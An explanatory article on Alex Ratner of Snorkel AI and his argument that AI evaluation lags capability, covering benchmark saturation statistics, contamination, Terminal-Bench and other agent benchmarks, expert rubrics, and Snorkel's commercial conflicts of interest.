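# Alex Ratner on AI evaluation and benchmark saturation

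## Who is Alex Ratner, and what does he say is wrong with AI evaluation?

Alex Ratner is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Snorkel AI, a California company that sells data to the developers of AI models. Developers need data to train their models and to evaluate them by setting tasks and scoring the responses. Ratner thinks evaluation has fallen behind, and that developers can now build systems whose abilities nobody can measure well. Until that changes, he argues, nobody can reliably improve those systems or deploy them safely. Because Snorkel sells a remedy for this problem, it makes sense to look at his business before his argument.

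### From labelling rules to finished datasets

Ratner came to AI through a problem with patent records. In GAEA Talks' *Why Data Decides Who Wins AI with Snorkel CEO Alex Ratner*, a 2026 interview, he recalled trying to look up one company's patents while working in consulting after a degree in physics and mathematics. The records referred to IBM in forty or fifty different ways. Although the text of every patent fitted on a thumb drive, he could not get a simple answer from it.

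Ratner joined the Stanford AI Lab as a doctoral student in 2014, intending to work on algorithms. According to *How Snorkel’s Obsession with Data Fuels Its Success in Enterprise AI*, a profile by Greylock, one of Snorkel's investors, people from across the campus kept asking him for help with labelling instead. Labelling means marking examples with the right answers so that a model can learn from them, such as whether an X-ray shows cancer. Genomics researchers had thousands of patient records to label. Few people in the lab considered this research. Ratner told the podcast Chain of Thought in April 2026 that a friend had taken him aside and warned him that he would never publish.

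The Snorkel project, which Snorkel AI dates to 2015, replaced hand labelling with rules written by experts. Ratner worked on it with his adviser, Christopher Ré, and several fellow students. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020), he explained that a doctor need not mark each X-ray "yes" or "no" but could describe what in the image had led to the verdict, such as a blob or a jagged edge. Each rule becomes a short piece of code that votes on the label for every record. Many of the rules are poor, they overlap and contradict one another, and there are no correct labels to check them against. Snorkel's software therefore estimates each rule's reliability from the pattern of agreements and conflicts among the rules, weights the votes accordingly and gives each record one label. An ordinary model then trains on those labels. If the definition of a category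 changes, the expert edits a rule and reruns the code, whereas hand labellers would have to start over.

Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), including Ratner, tested a version of the method on three classification tasks at Google. The resulting models performed about as well as models trained on tens of thousands of hand-labelled examples.

This work led Ratner to a general idea he calls data-centric AI, which is that teams should change a model's behavior by changing its data rather than the algorithm. He told Chain of Thought that about 95% of teams now work this way, though he admitted he did not know the right figure. The idea also applies to evaluation, because Ratner sees a test as another kind of data. A test shows where a model falls short, and the team then adds data to fix the problem.

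He and his colleagues founded the company in 2019. Its first product, Snorkel Flow, turned the rule-writing method into software for banks, insurers and government agencies. In August 2021 the company was valued at $1 billion (Vanian, 2021, *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion*). After that its valuation grew slowly, reaching $1.3 billion when Snorkel raised $100 million in May 2025 (Chowdhry, 2025, *Snorkel AI*).

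In 2025 Snorkel switched from selling software that customers used to make their own training data to selling finished datasets, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A dataset may now include tasks, a simulated workstation to do them on, and several pages of grading criteria. Tens of thousands of human experts help produce the tasks. Ratner says the buyers include nearly all the major AI labs, as well as specialist firms such as Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. On 22 September 2026 Snorkel AI (2026) announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about 2.7 times its valuation sixteen months earlier.

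Ratner wrote that week, in a post that Deutscher quotes, that Snorkel's annualised run rate had passed $375 million. A run rate projects revenue from a recent short period over a full year, so this is not what the company earned in the previous twelve months. *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a Reuters exclusive, gives both that figure and "more than $350 million", which are compatible.

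The sources disagree mainly about the starting point. 張 puts the run rate a year earlier at about $20 million, while Latka's *Snorkel AI revenue, valuation & funding*, an online company profile, gives revenue of $148 million. Snorkel grew about eighteenfold from the first figure, or about two and a half times from the second. Ratner says Snorkel has grown more than 18 times since it launched the new data business nearly a year before. Dividing $375 million by 18 gives just under $21 million, so his claim fits 張's figure but not Latka's. Latka also lists the run rate as if it were annual revenue, which is a reason to doubt its figures. But the $20 million may cover only the new business and leave out older software sales, in which case the company as a whole grew less than eighteenfold.

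Ratner told Chain of Thought that most of the data Snorkel makes is valuable only if it exposes gaps in a model, and that "sometimes that's the only thing we get paid for". On GAEA Talks, he said that 90% of the data has to be hard for the model to get right. He also told the audience to take his forecast of a rising need for benchmarks "with a slight grain of salt", given his commercial stake in building them.

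Ratner is candid about his stake. He probably sees more failures of leading models than almost anyone outside the labs. But his company goes looking for failures, so the ones it collects cannot show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

### The terms of the argument

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that developers use together to compare AI models. HumanEval, for example, consists of short programming problems, and a program grades each answer by running tests on it.

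A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the top, that it no longer separates them. HumanEval is saturated. Snorkel AI's *Agentic AI evaluation* (2026), a company summary of a talk by Ratner, puts scores on it at about 95%.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. A model trained on both may reproduce the answers without being able to solve the problems.

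An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a search engine. A coding agent might open a project's files, change several of them, run the tests and try again when one fails.

The environment is the simulated workplace in which developers train or test an agent. For the coding agent, it could be a copy of a company's code and messages from an invented manager.

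### The argument, step by step

Ratner begins with the time when state-of-the-art models could tell cats from dogs. Testing them was easy because anyone could label the photographs correctly. Researchers could label a hundred, hold them back from training and count how many the model got right.

Agents do work that is harder to grade than a multiple-choice test. Ratner's example on Chain of Thought was a set of legal research tasks that Snorkel helped Harvey build, each of which might take a lawyer five, ten or fifteen hours. A program can instantly check a multiple-choice answer, but the answer to a legal research question may be a thirty-page document with fifty citations. Before anyone can grade that document, someone who knows law has to decide what the agent should have done, which materials it should have had and what a good memo contains. Ratner says that "to measure is to define."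 He sorts the difficulties along three axes: how much an agent has to take in, how long it has to work, and how complicated its output is.

Ratner argues that without measurement, developers cannot improve an agent and companies cannot safely deploy it. Someone experimenting with a coding agent at home can tolerate surprises, but companies cannot when mistakes are expensive. Monitoring everything an agent does is not enough, according to the company's summary of his talk, because only a benchmark shows whether the agent was right.

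This step is weaker than it sounds. Ratner himself says that people already use agents in these complicated settings, so the lack of good tests has not stopped deployment. He must mean that such deployment is irresponsible, and he does use the word "responsibly."

His claim about improvement is in tension with his own premise. If ability has grown faster than measurement, models must have got better at things that nobody was measuring well. A much weaker claim than "can't improve" still holds. Labs improve models on the tasks they can score, and some of the gain carries over to other tasks, but without tests nobody knows how much. That uncertainty matters to a company deciding whether to trust an agent with its own work.

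In April 2026, Ratner called the gap "a hypothesis that I think many share". Snorkel's summary of his talk, published in June, states it as a fact and uses "arguably" only for the claim that this is the first time measurement has fallen behind in the field. The summary's evidence is that agents score above 90% on a test and then underperform in real settings, but it doesn't say by how much, so "hypothesis" is the better word.

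### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

Ratner thinks people are wrong to assume that a model that can solve olympiad problems can also handle routine office work. The boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly is irregular and hard to predict, which he describes with the common phrase "jagged frontier." Strong results on one kind of task therefore don't remove the need to test others.

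It builds on an older observation called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Ratner's current example is programming, where models now beat most people at competition problems, yet a coding agent may fail at a more mundane job with messy instructions, many steps and shifting goals.

His explanation is that a competition problem fits into a paragraph and a program can check the answer, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for outputs that pass a check. A new feature in a commercial product depends on a lot of surrounding context, and no single test can show whether it is good. A high score on competition problems is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will build product features, and a company that cares about that work will have to test it.

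The best AI models also improve quickly, so any particular example of failure is soon out of date. In November 2026, Ratner's colleagues at Snorkel AI reported that Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 scored 71% on 26 difficult coding tasks, up from 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

In both interviews, Ratner illustrated the paradox with a story about an early academic summer programme on AI in the 1980s, whose organisers gave a single intern the whole of computer vision as a summer project because even babies can see. The story almost certainly goes back to MIT's Summer Vision Project, which Seymour Papert proposed about two decades earlier, in July 1966, and planned for a group of summer workers. Moravec wrote about his paradox in the 1980s, which may be how the story came to be placed in that decade. The error doesn't weaken Ratner's argument, because Papert's group did badly underestimate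 the difficulty of vision.

### From company chatbots to frontier agents

Ratner's emphasis has changed since 2024, when he was addressing companies that had a promising chatbot demonstration but no working product. In Snorkel AI's *Crossing the demo-to-production chasm with Snorkel Custom* (2024), he announced a service for these companies that began with a benchmark for the customer's own use and ended with a model tuned on the customer's own data. That October, Snorkel AI added evaluation tools to its software for the same purpose, as it announced in *Snorkel Launches Advanced Data-Centric AI Capabilities for Evaluation and Fine Tuning*.

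Ratner began posting about agents in May 2025, still with a focus on enterprises. In *Building the Data Development Platform for Specialized AI*, he presented expert data and evaluation as the way for companies to build specialised agents. A companion piece, Snorkel AI's *Data-centric development of an enterprise AI agent with Snorkel* (2025), walked through one case. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Ratner*, a digest of Ratner's statements, the case concerned insurance, and expert underwriters helped choose the test tasks and judge the answers.

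By 2026 he was talking about the leading labs, tasks that would take a person days or weeks, and public benchmarks for the whole field, some of which Snorkel now funds. This shift followed a change in Snorkel's customers, which does not make his newer claims wrong. In 2024, as in 2026, the benchmark came before any work on the model. He still expects every company to run its own tests eventually.

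"Demo purgatory", which appears in the podcast's notes, was the host's phrase, not Ratner's, as Buteau points out. Ratner also posts on X, where he promises the same narrow focus on AI data. The last two dates below are when Snorkel listed the interviews on its press page, beside Snorkel AI's *Here are the 24 US AI startups that have raised $100M* (2025).

| Date | Occasion | Whose words | Main subject | Source |
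|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2024 | Post launching Snorkel Custom | Ratner | Benchmarks for one company's use | Snorkel AI |
| May 2025 | Post on the data development platform | Ratner | Expert data for specialised agents | Ratner |
| 29 May 2025 | Post on building an enterprise agent | Ratner | Test set and graders | Snorkel AI |
| April 2026 | Podcast interview | Ratner | The evaluation gap as a hypothesis | Chain of Thought |
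| 2026 | Interview at the HumanX conference | Ratner | Saturation, and his commercial stake | GAEA Talks |
| June 2026 | Summary of his talk at the @Scale conference | Snorkel staff | Why agents are hard to measure | Snorkel AI |
| September 2026 | Post on the new funding | Ratner, as quoted in the press | Growth of the data business | Deutscher |
| 24 September 2026 | Interview | Ratner | Data-centric AI | Snorkel AI |
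| 8 October 2026 | Interview | Ratner | The funding round and AI's "next frontier" | Snorkel AI |

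## How far is he right that public benchmarks are saturated or gamed?

Ratner wants developers and companies to keep public benchmarks and add private tests, along with tests built for one particular use. On Chain of Thought, he called public benchmarks "critical" because anyone can use them to see where AI works and where it fails. He acknowledged the backlash over benchmaxxing, which means tuning a model to score well on a benchmark without a matching gain in real ability. He compared benchmaxxing to studying for the test without learning the subject, but said a tool keeps its value even when people overuse it.

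Ratner described overfitting, which happens when developers tune a model so closely to a test that the gain doesn't carry over to similar work. This differs from contamination because developers can overfit without ever seeing a test question, for instance by training on thousands of tasks in the same format. When he discussed public benchmarks, Ratner did not allege contamination or name any lab that had overfitted.

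Ratner's company, Snorkel AI, lists contamination in *$30M for the next wave of open benchmarks* (2026) among the flaws it offers to look for in other teams' benchmarks. Snorkel isn't claiming that those benchmarks are contaminated by offering to check them, so evidence of contamination has to come from other sources.

### How close is too close?

HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Suppose one model scores 94% on it and another 95%. The gap comes to about two problems.

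We can test whether a two-problem gap is more than luck by treating the 164 problems as a sample of all the similar problems someone could have written. A score *s* on *n* problems then has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is the typical amount that luck shifts the score. That is about 1.9 points for the first model and 1.7 for the second. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points, more than twice the gap. A rival to the 95% model would need to score nearly 99% before anyone could rule out luck at the usual 95% confidence level.

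The results are not fully independent, because both models attempt the same problems. If they fail mostly the same ones, the error is smaller than 2.5 points. But then the comparison depends only on the two problems where they differ, and if the models were equally good, one of them would still solve both of those problems half the time by chance.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow, and stagnated when the scores are alike but well below that maximum.

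They measure this with the index exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate. They count a value of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

So Ratner is right that saturation is common. The figure of 29 is rough, though, partly because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it also counts benchmarks on which every leading model does badly. For example, on SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, one of Snorkel's own tests, which covers insurance underwriting and wasn't in the study, the top three models score 30.5%, 30.4% and 30.0%. The test barely separates the leading models, even though they are far from solving it.

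The other reason is that the index uses the square root of the number of questions, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. A test of 10,000 questions therefore counts as one of 100. If the top five models on it ranged from 77% to 80%, ordinary statistics would easily separate first from fifth, but the index would classify the benchmark as saturated. When the paper uses the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks keep nearly the same order, but only 18% stay in the same one of the five bands.

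### Age, size, experts and secrecy

Akhtar and colleagues found that about 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend with age is not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they considered all the factors together. The 43% figure is more useful for Ratner's argument because it means that many new benchmarks saturate quickly too.

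The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error, which gives the same gap between two models more weight. Making tests larger is still good advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This result is the most favorable to Snorkel, which sells expert work, although the authors warn that they could not fully separate the effect of expertise from that of age. Expert-written benchmarks can also become saturated over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians.

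The study found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although hidden test questions were expected to slow it. It advises against relying on secrecy, since developers can train towards a familiar kind of task without seeing the questions. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is enough to show that secrecy doesn't guarantee protection but too few to show that it doesn't help. The result also doesn't affect Ratner's better reason for private tests, which is that a company's own test can cover the work it does.

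### What happened to the scores after June

In its June summary of Ratner's talk, Snorkel AI reported a score of about 83% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents do software tasks by typing commands into a terminal. That matches the official leaderboard, which lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

By 1 October the top four models scored between 85.0% and 87.6%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). OpenAI's own figures are higher, at 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.9% when several copies work together, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026).

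These differences are smaller than the effect of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Fewer than three points separate the top four models at Vals, while GPT-5.5 scores 78.2% on the official leaderboard with one harness and 83.4% with another, and OpenAI reports 88.0%. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, now lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 as a legacy test in its methods guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

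Snorkel forecast that the next version, Terminal-Bench 3.0, would push failure rates "well past 80%". The benchmark came out in July with 74 tasks. At launch, Terminal-Bench reported that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4% and Fable 5 passed 33.8%, so both failed about 66% of the time. The other six models tested passed between 5% and 21%. The average failure rate across all eight was just under 80%, so the forecast was roughly right for a typical model but clearly wrong for the best ones, including Fable 5, which was already out when Snorkel published the forecast.

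The best score soon rose. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, resolved 43.5% of the tasks. 0dev's *Opus 5 Achieves New State-of-the-Art in Agentic Terminal Coding Benchmark* gives 43.3% on Frontier-Bench, a name that Terminal-Bench 3.0 had for a while before its makers changed it back.

In August the Terminal-Bench team replaced the previous version of the benchmark with version 4.0. According to Terminal-Bench, the team dropped eight tasks, two of them because every current model solved them every time and two because solutions had become public. It also fixed 19 others and gave agents eight hours for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score, 64.8%, on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, which includes models released up to the end of September.

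Some of the climb from 34% to 65% came from changes to the test or how it was run, since Fable 5's score rose from 33.8% to 44.5% between the two versions. On version 4.0 alone, the best score still rose very fast, from 44.5% for Fable 5 to 64.8% for Opus 5.5, with the two models released fifteen weeks apart.

The table shows six models' scores on all three versions. The first two score columns come from the benchmark's makers, and the last comes from Snorkel's leaderboard.

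| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Gap between best and worst | 9.2 points | 19.5 points | 32.1 points |

The six look nearly equal on version 2.1, but harder tasks show differences between them. This is good evidence for Ratner's view that public benchmarks are worth replacing once they become saturated.

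Snorkel's other figure was for ProgramBench, in which agents recreate whole programs. In June, agents got the program completely right in only a low single-digit percentage of cases. Results on a similar benchmark, MirrorCode, suggest that such low scores may not last. In MirrorCode, from the research group Epoch AI and the evaluator METR, agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, but they can read its documentation and run the original. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark at Epoch, had intended it to be very hard, but before its release AI systems could already do many of the early tasks, including one that he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

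Snorkel also supports Agents' Last Exam, a collection of more than a thousand professional tasks built with over 250 industry experts. In one task, the agent turns a company's annual report into structured financial data, which a program checks against a hidden answer. In June 2026, agents fully completed an average of 2.6% of the tasks in the hardest of its three tiers.

Snorkel's leaderboard now lists Opus 5.5 at 38.2%, while LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* lists a 60.0% score that OpenAI reported in October. The two scores come from different versions of the exam, and neither is for the hardest tier alone, so the difference between either score and the 2.6% doesn't measure progress.

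Critics also dispute what the benchmark covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that picking tasks from a government list of occupations is a mistake, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields such as chip design and biology. They are promoting a rival benchmark built on that principle.

### Leaked answers and broken tasks

The best-known evidence of contamination concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. A model has to write a fix, and a program runs tests to check it. OpenAI stopped relying on the benchmark in February 2026 after auditing it. According to Akhtar and colleagues, the audit found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Scores also depended more and more on whether a model had seen the projects in training, and less on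 how well it could program.

Bad tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so a model stuck at a given score on such a benchmark may be better or worse at programming than the score suggests, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The audit supports a more serious charge than the overfitting Ratner described on the podcast, since a lab that overfits has at least trained its model to do a kind of task.

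Terminal-Bench had broken tasks as well. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, or 31%. According to a social-media post collected by Backlist, every model's score then rose by 6 to 12 points, the equivalent of five to eleven tasks. Some of the earlier failures were due to faulty tasks, since the models themselves had not improved.

This complicates Ratner's argument. He and Snorkel point to low scores on new benchmarks as a sign of how much agents still can't do. But a low score can also mean that the instructions were unclear or the tests were wrong, and people have had the least time to find such errors in new benchmarks. Some of the eight tasks that the Terminal-Bench team dropped in August had quality problems, even though experts had reviewed every task before release.

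### Does saturation matter?

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, is much less worried about saturation. He said on Epoch's podcast that a saturated benchmark "is not a problem", because a score near 100% shows something definite about what models can do, even if they reach it on the day the test is released. He believes this may be a golden age of benchmarking, since capable models leave more to find out.

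His example of a durable benchmark is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and tested on one another. It dates from late 2023 and, by his estimate, lasted about two years. Harder benchmarks cost more, but he expects people to pay because the answers also matter more. If someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a useful task and it still fails, that task could go into a new benchmark.

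Burnham's view is compatible with much of Ratner's, since both want people to keep building harder tests. But Ratner thinks measurement has fallen behind, whereas Burnham thinks benchmarks answer a smaller share of people's questions but provide more information in total. Both could be true. A company that needs to know whether an agent can handle its contracts will care about the share, because its question may be among the unanswered ones.

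Adamczewski's view is closer to Ratner's. He said that in 2020 he would have expected an AI system that could answer half of the GPQA questions to have far larger economic effects than it did. He suspects that something about long, messy work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark. Burnham replied that people had read too much into the scores. A high GPQA score shows that a model can answer self-contained expert questions, which is all the benchmark ever covered.

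Recent evidence supports Adamczewski's suspicion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The result fits the pattern Ratner describes, though it comes from one organisation with demanding standards.

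Near-perfect scores can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on families of four similar, simple problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Much of that drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters for agents, which may have to get dozens of steps right.

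The stricter scoring also separated the top five models more clearly. Their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, whereas their single-attempt scores were within two points of one another. The problems were the same, so a developer can sometimes make a saturated benchmark useful again by changing how it is scored.

### Paying for public benchmarks

John Yang, a co-creator of SWE-bench, told TechCrunch in November 2025 that he feared a future in which benchmarks become specific to companies. If every lab and customer used its own private test, outsiders could no longer compare models. Ratner wants private tests to supplement public ones, but his company, Snorkel, supplies data to individual customers, so Yang's worry applies to the market Snorkel is helping to build.

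Snorkel's practical answer is the Open Benchmarks Grants, launched in February 2026 with $3 million for academic and open-source teams. In *Closing the evaluation gap in agentic AI*, Snorkel promised funding, data from experts and help with research and engineering. Partners such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, contribute credits and advice. On 7 October Snorkel raised the commitment to $30 million. By then it counted more than 25 benchmarks funded or in development, including Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam. Part of the money may stay within the company, since the support includes its own researchers' time and access to its network of experts.

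The programme makes available more tests that anyone can inspect, which is what Yang wants. But Snorkel has a conflict of interest. It sells training data for agents, and a lab that wants a better score on one of the programme's benchmarks has a reason to buy data that resembles it. Two of the six steering committee members are Christopher Ré, who co-founded Snorkel, and Fred Sala, its chief scientist. Snorkel also advertises that the leading labs cited benchmarks from the programme when they launched their September 2026 models. Other backers have conflicts too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sponsored Terminal-Bench 3.0, which ranks their models.

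## Would expert rubrics and agent tests measure AI better?

Ratner wants tests that look more like paid work. An agent gets a messy job, works on it for hours, and hands in a result that a grader marks against criteria written by experts. Such tests could cover more of what people use agents for. But their scores depend on human judgment, or a model's imitation of it, whereas a program can score HumanEval just by running unit tests.

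### Three ways to make a test more realistic

On Chain of Thought, Ratner described three axes along which tests should grow. He presented them as Snorkel's shared framework, which his colleague Vincent Sunn Chen had set out in a February 2026 post for Snorkel AI. Ratner explained the axes with programming examples, and an invented task of the same kind shows how they work. In the simple form of the task, a model reads one paragraph and gets one attempt to write a function that adds up a list of invoices. A program then checks the total.

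Environment complexity is how much the agent has to take into account. At a real company, the totals might have to appear on the customers' billing page. The agent would need to find the right code among several codebases, read the ticket and the discussion on Slack, follow the company's rules and use its internal tools. Chen also counts images, audio, and other people and agents working on the same code.

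Autonomy horizon is how many steps the work takes and whether the goal changes along the way. Halfway through the billing job, a product manager might ask for totals in several currencies. If the agent had assumed that every amount was in dollars, it would have to undo that decision.

Output complexity is how hard the result is to grade. The agent now hands in changes to a dozen files and documentation. Tests can show whether the totals are right, but not whether another engineer could maintain the code. Ratner suggests judging maintainability with style checks, intermediate milestones and rubrics. Chen also wants tests of whether an agent knows when to stop, refuse or ask for help.

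The axes overlap, since a larger codebase usually means more steps and a result that is harder to grade. If an agent fails a test that is demanding in all three ways, the score alone doesn't show which one caused the failure.

### What one test item contains

Ratner compares older tests to the SAT, which needs only questions and an answer key. He compares the new ones to sending a student to the library to write a book report. That takes five things:

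- The task is the subject of the report and the themes it should cover.
- The environment is the desk, the pencil and the library computer.
- The reference answer is an example of a very good report.
- The rubric is the set of guidelines for grading.
- The verifier is whoever, or whatever, applies them.

Some tests also need a simulated person for the agent to talk to.

Ratner therefore thinks the distinction between "data" and "environments" is mostly marketing. A useful test item contains both, and he argues that a team has to design them together. For example, if the task is to merge duplicate customer records, someone has to put convincing duplicates in the simulated database.

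Ratner scorns firms that sell only environments. He says they hack together a copy of some customer-management software, sell it to ten labs, annualise the revenue and raise money, because they "don't really understand how AI works". He named no firm and gave no evidence, and these firms compete with his company, Snorkel. He has since publicised an annualised figure for Snorkel too. His point about design is stronger, but it shows only that somebody must fit the tasks to the environment, and a lab could buy the environment and write the tasks itself.

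### Longer jobs with changing requirements

Ratner's example of a test with shifting goals is *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), named after "slop", slang for bulky, low-quality AI output. It contains 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and must extend the code it wrote earlier. It can see that code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

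In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code, at first only in Python, then also in JavaScript and C++. Later the agent has to add searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of the tool at the start will have a lot to rewrite.

The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, and none completed a whole problem. This scoring is harsh because each checkpoint repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when only the new tests at each checkpoint were counted.

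The team also measured the quality of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate others or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) counts the independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that is in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths in 100 lines, and four with 5 paths in 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the others have 25 each, so erosion is 160/260, or 62%.

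Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Among 473 public Python projects used for comparison, erosion rose in 53%, and the agents' code was on average twice as eroded as the projects' code. The comparison is rough because the agents wrote small programs from scratch, while many of the projects were large and long established.

Telling the agents to avoid slop helped. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it then passed only 9.2% of the checkpoints.

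This supports Ratner's case for longer tests, since a benchmark that ends after one answer cannot show what happens when an agent has to keep working with its own design. SlopCodeBench has also stayed hard. The best score on the more lenient count is now 32.1%, according to Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* page, which also lists the leaders on other benchmarks. That is eight checkpoints better than GPT-5.5, and scores have risen much more slowly than on Terminal-Bench. Snorkel helped pay for the research, and its chief scientist, Fred Sala, is a co-author.

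*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark with Snorkel co-authors, tests whether agents learn from experience. It gives them sequences of related problems in six fields, from software to forecasting disease outbreaks. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, and halfway through someone reorganises the tables. The researchers ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems and measured the difference, so the score excludes what the model could already do. The best system, which simply kept the whole history in the model's context, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement, more than the systems with purpose-built memory.

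### How a rubric becomes a ranking

Programs can score both of those benchmarks, but a legal memo needs a rubric whose weights somebody has to choose. In this invented example, two models each write a memo, and a lawyer marks each memo out of 100 on four criteria.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the controlling cases | 90 | 70 | 40% | 35% |
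| Applies them to the facts | 60 | 85 | 30% | 35% |
| Cites sources accurately | 70 | 70 | 20% | 20% |
| Writes clearly | 80 | 75 | 10% | 10% |
| **Weighted total, first weights** | **76** | **75** | | |
| **Weighted total, second weights** | **74.5** | **75.75** | | |

Moving five points of weight from finding cases to applying them puts Model B ahead, although neither memo has changed. Experienced lawyers could reasonably prefer either set of weights.

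The choice of pass mark can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose each model writes ten memos, scored under the first weights. Model A scores 76 every time, while Model B scores 90 on five and 60 on the other five. If the pass mark is 75, all ten of A's memos pass and five of B's do. If it is 77, none of A's pass and five of B's still do.

Harvey had to choose a pass mark for the research benchmark that Ratner described on the podcast. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) explains that Harvey and Snorkel looked for US case law questions that leading models could not solve even with web search. The agent has to find the cases and write an answer that cites them. In one task, a buyer has promised to pay more for a business if it earns enough, then reorganises it in ways that may reduce those earnings. The agent has to assess whether the buyer broke the contract.

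Harvey found that answers generally stopped being useful to a lawyer when they met fewer than 60% of the criteria. A slightly wrong analysis that cited the right cases could still give the lawyer a head start. It is sensible to base a pass mark on what the lawyer can do with the answer.

Toulme doesn't report any model's score. A score would be weak evidence of how well models do legal research in general, since Harvey and Snorkel picked the questions because models failed them. When Harvey introduced a later benchmark for legal agents, it described its earlier BigLaw Bench work as a test of short tasks, such as reading a contract and answering a question. Harvey may have meant the original 2024 tasks rather than the research ones.

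### Do rubric scores match expert judgment?

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) from Stanford, Snorkel and Harvey tested rubrics on 30 of the original BigLaw Bench tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality, which 51 practising lawyers then judged. On some tasks a lawyer scored each answer with Harvey's expert-written rubric, and on others the lawyer picked the better of two answers.

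The paired comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did. Their average rank correlation with it was 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores, on a scale where 1 means the right order every time and 0 means no relation. The paired comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7.

The gap between lawyers and rubrics was much smaller on single judgments. Lawyers picked the better answer in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubrics gave it the higher score in 54.2%, counting ties as half. The correlations are further apart because they pool many judgments on each task, so a modest advantage on each judgment produces a nearly perfect ranking. Individual rubric criteria also often failed to separate answers of different quality, with about three-quarters of single-criterion comparisons ending in ties.

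The team then had a model, GPT-5.4, grade the same work. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.200 with the lawyers' when both used rubrics, and 0.375 when both compared pairs. An expert's rubric therefore did not make the model grade like an expert, but the lawyers' own rubric scores were so noisy that no grader could have matched them closely.

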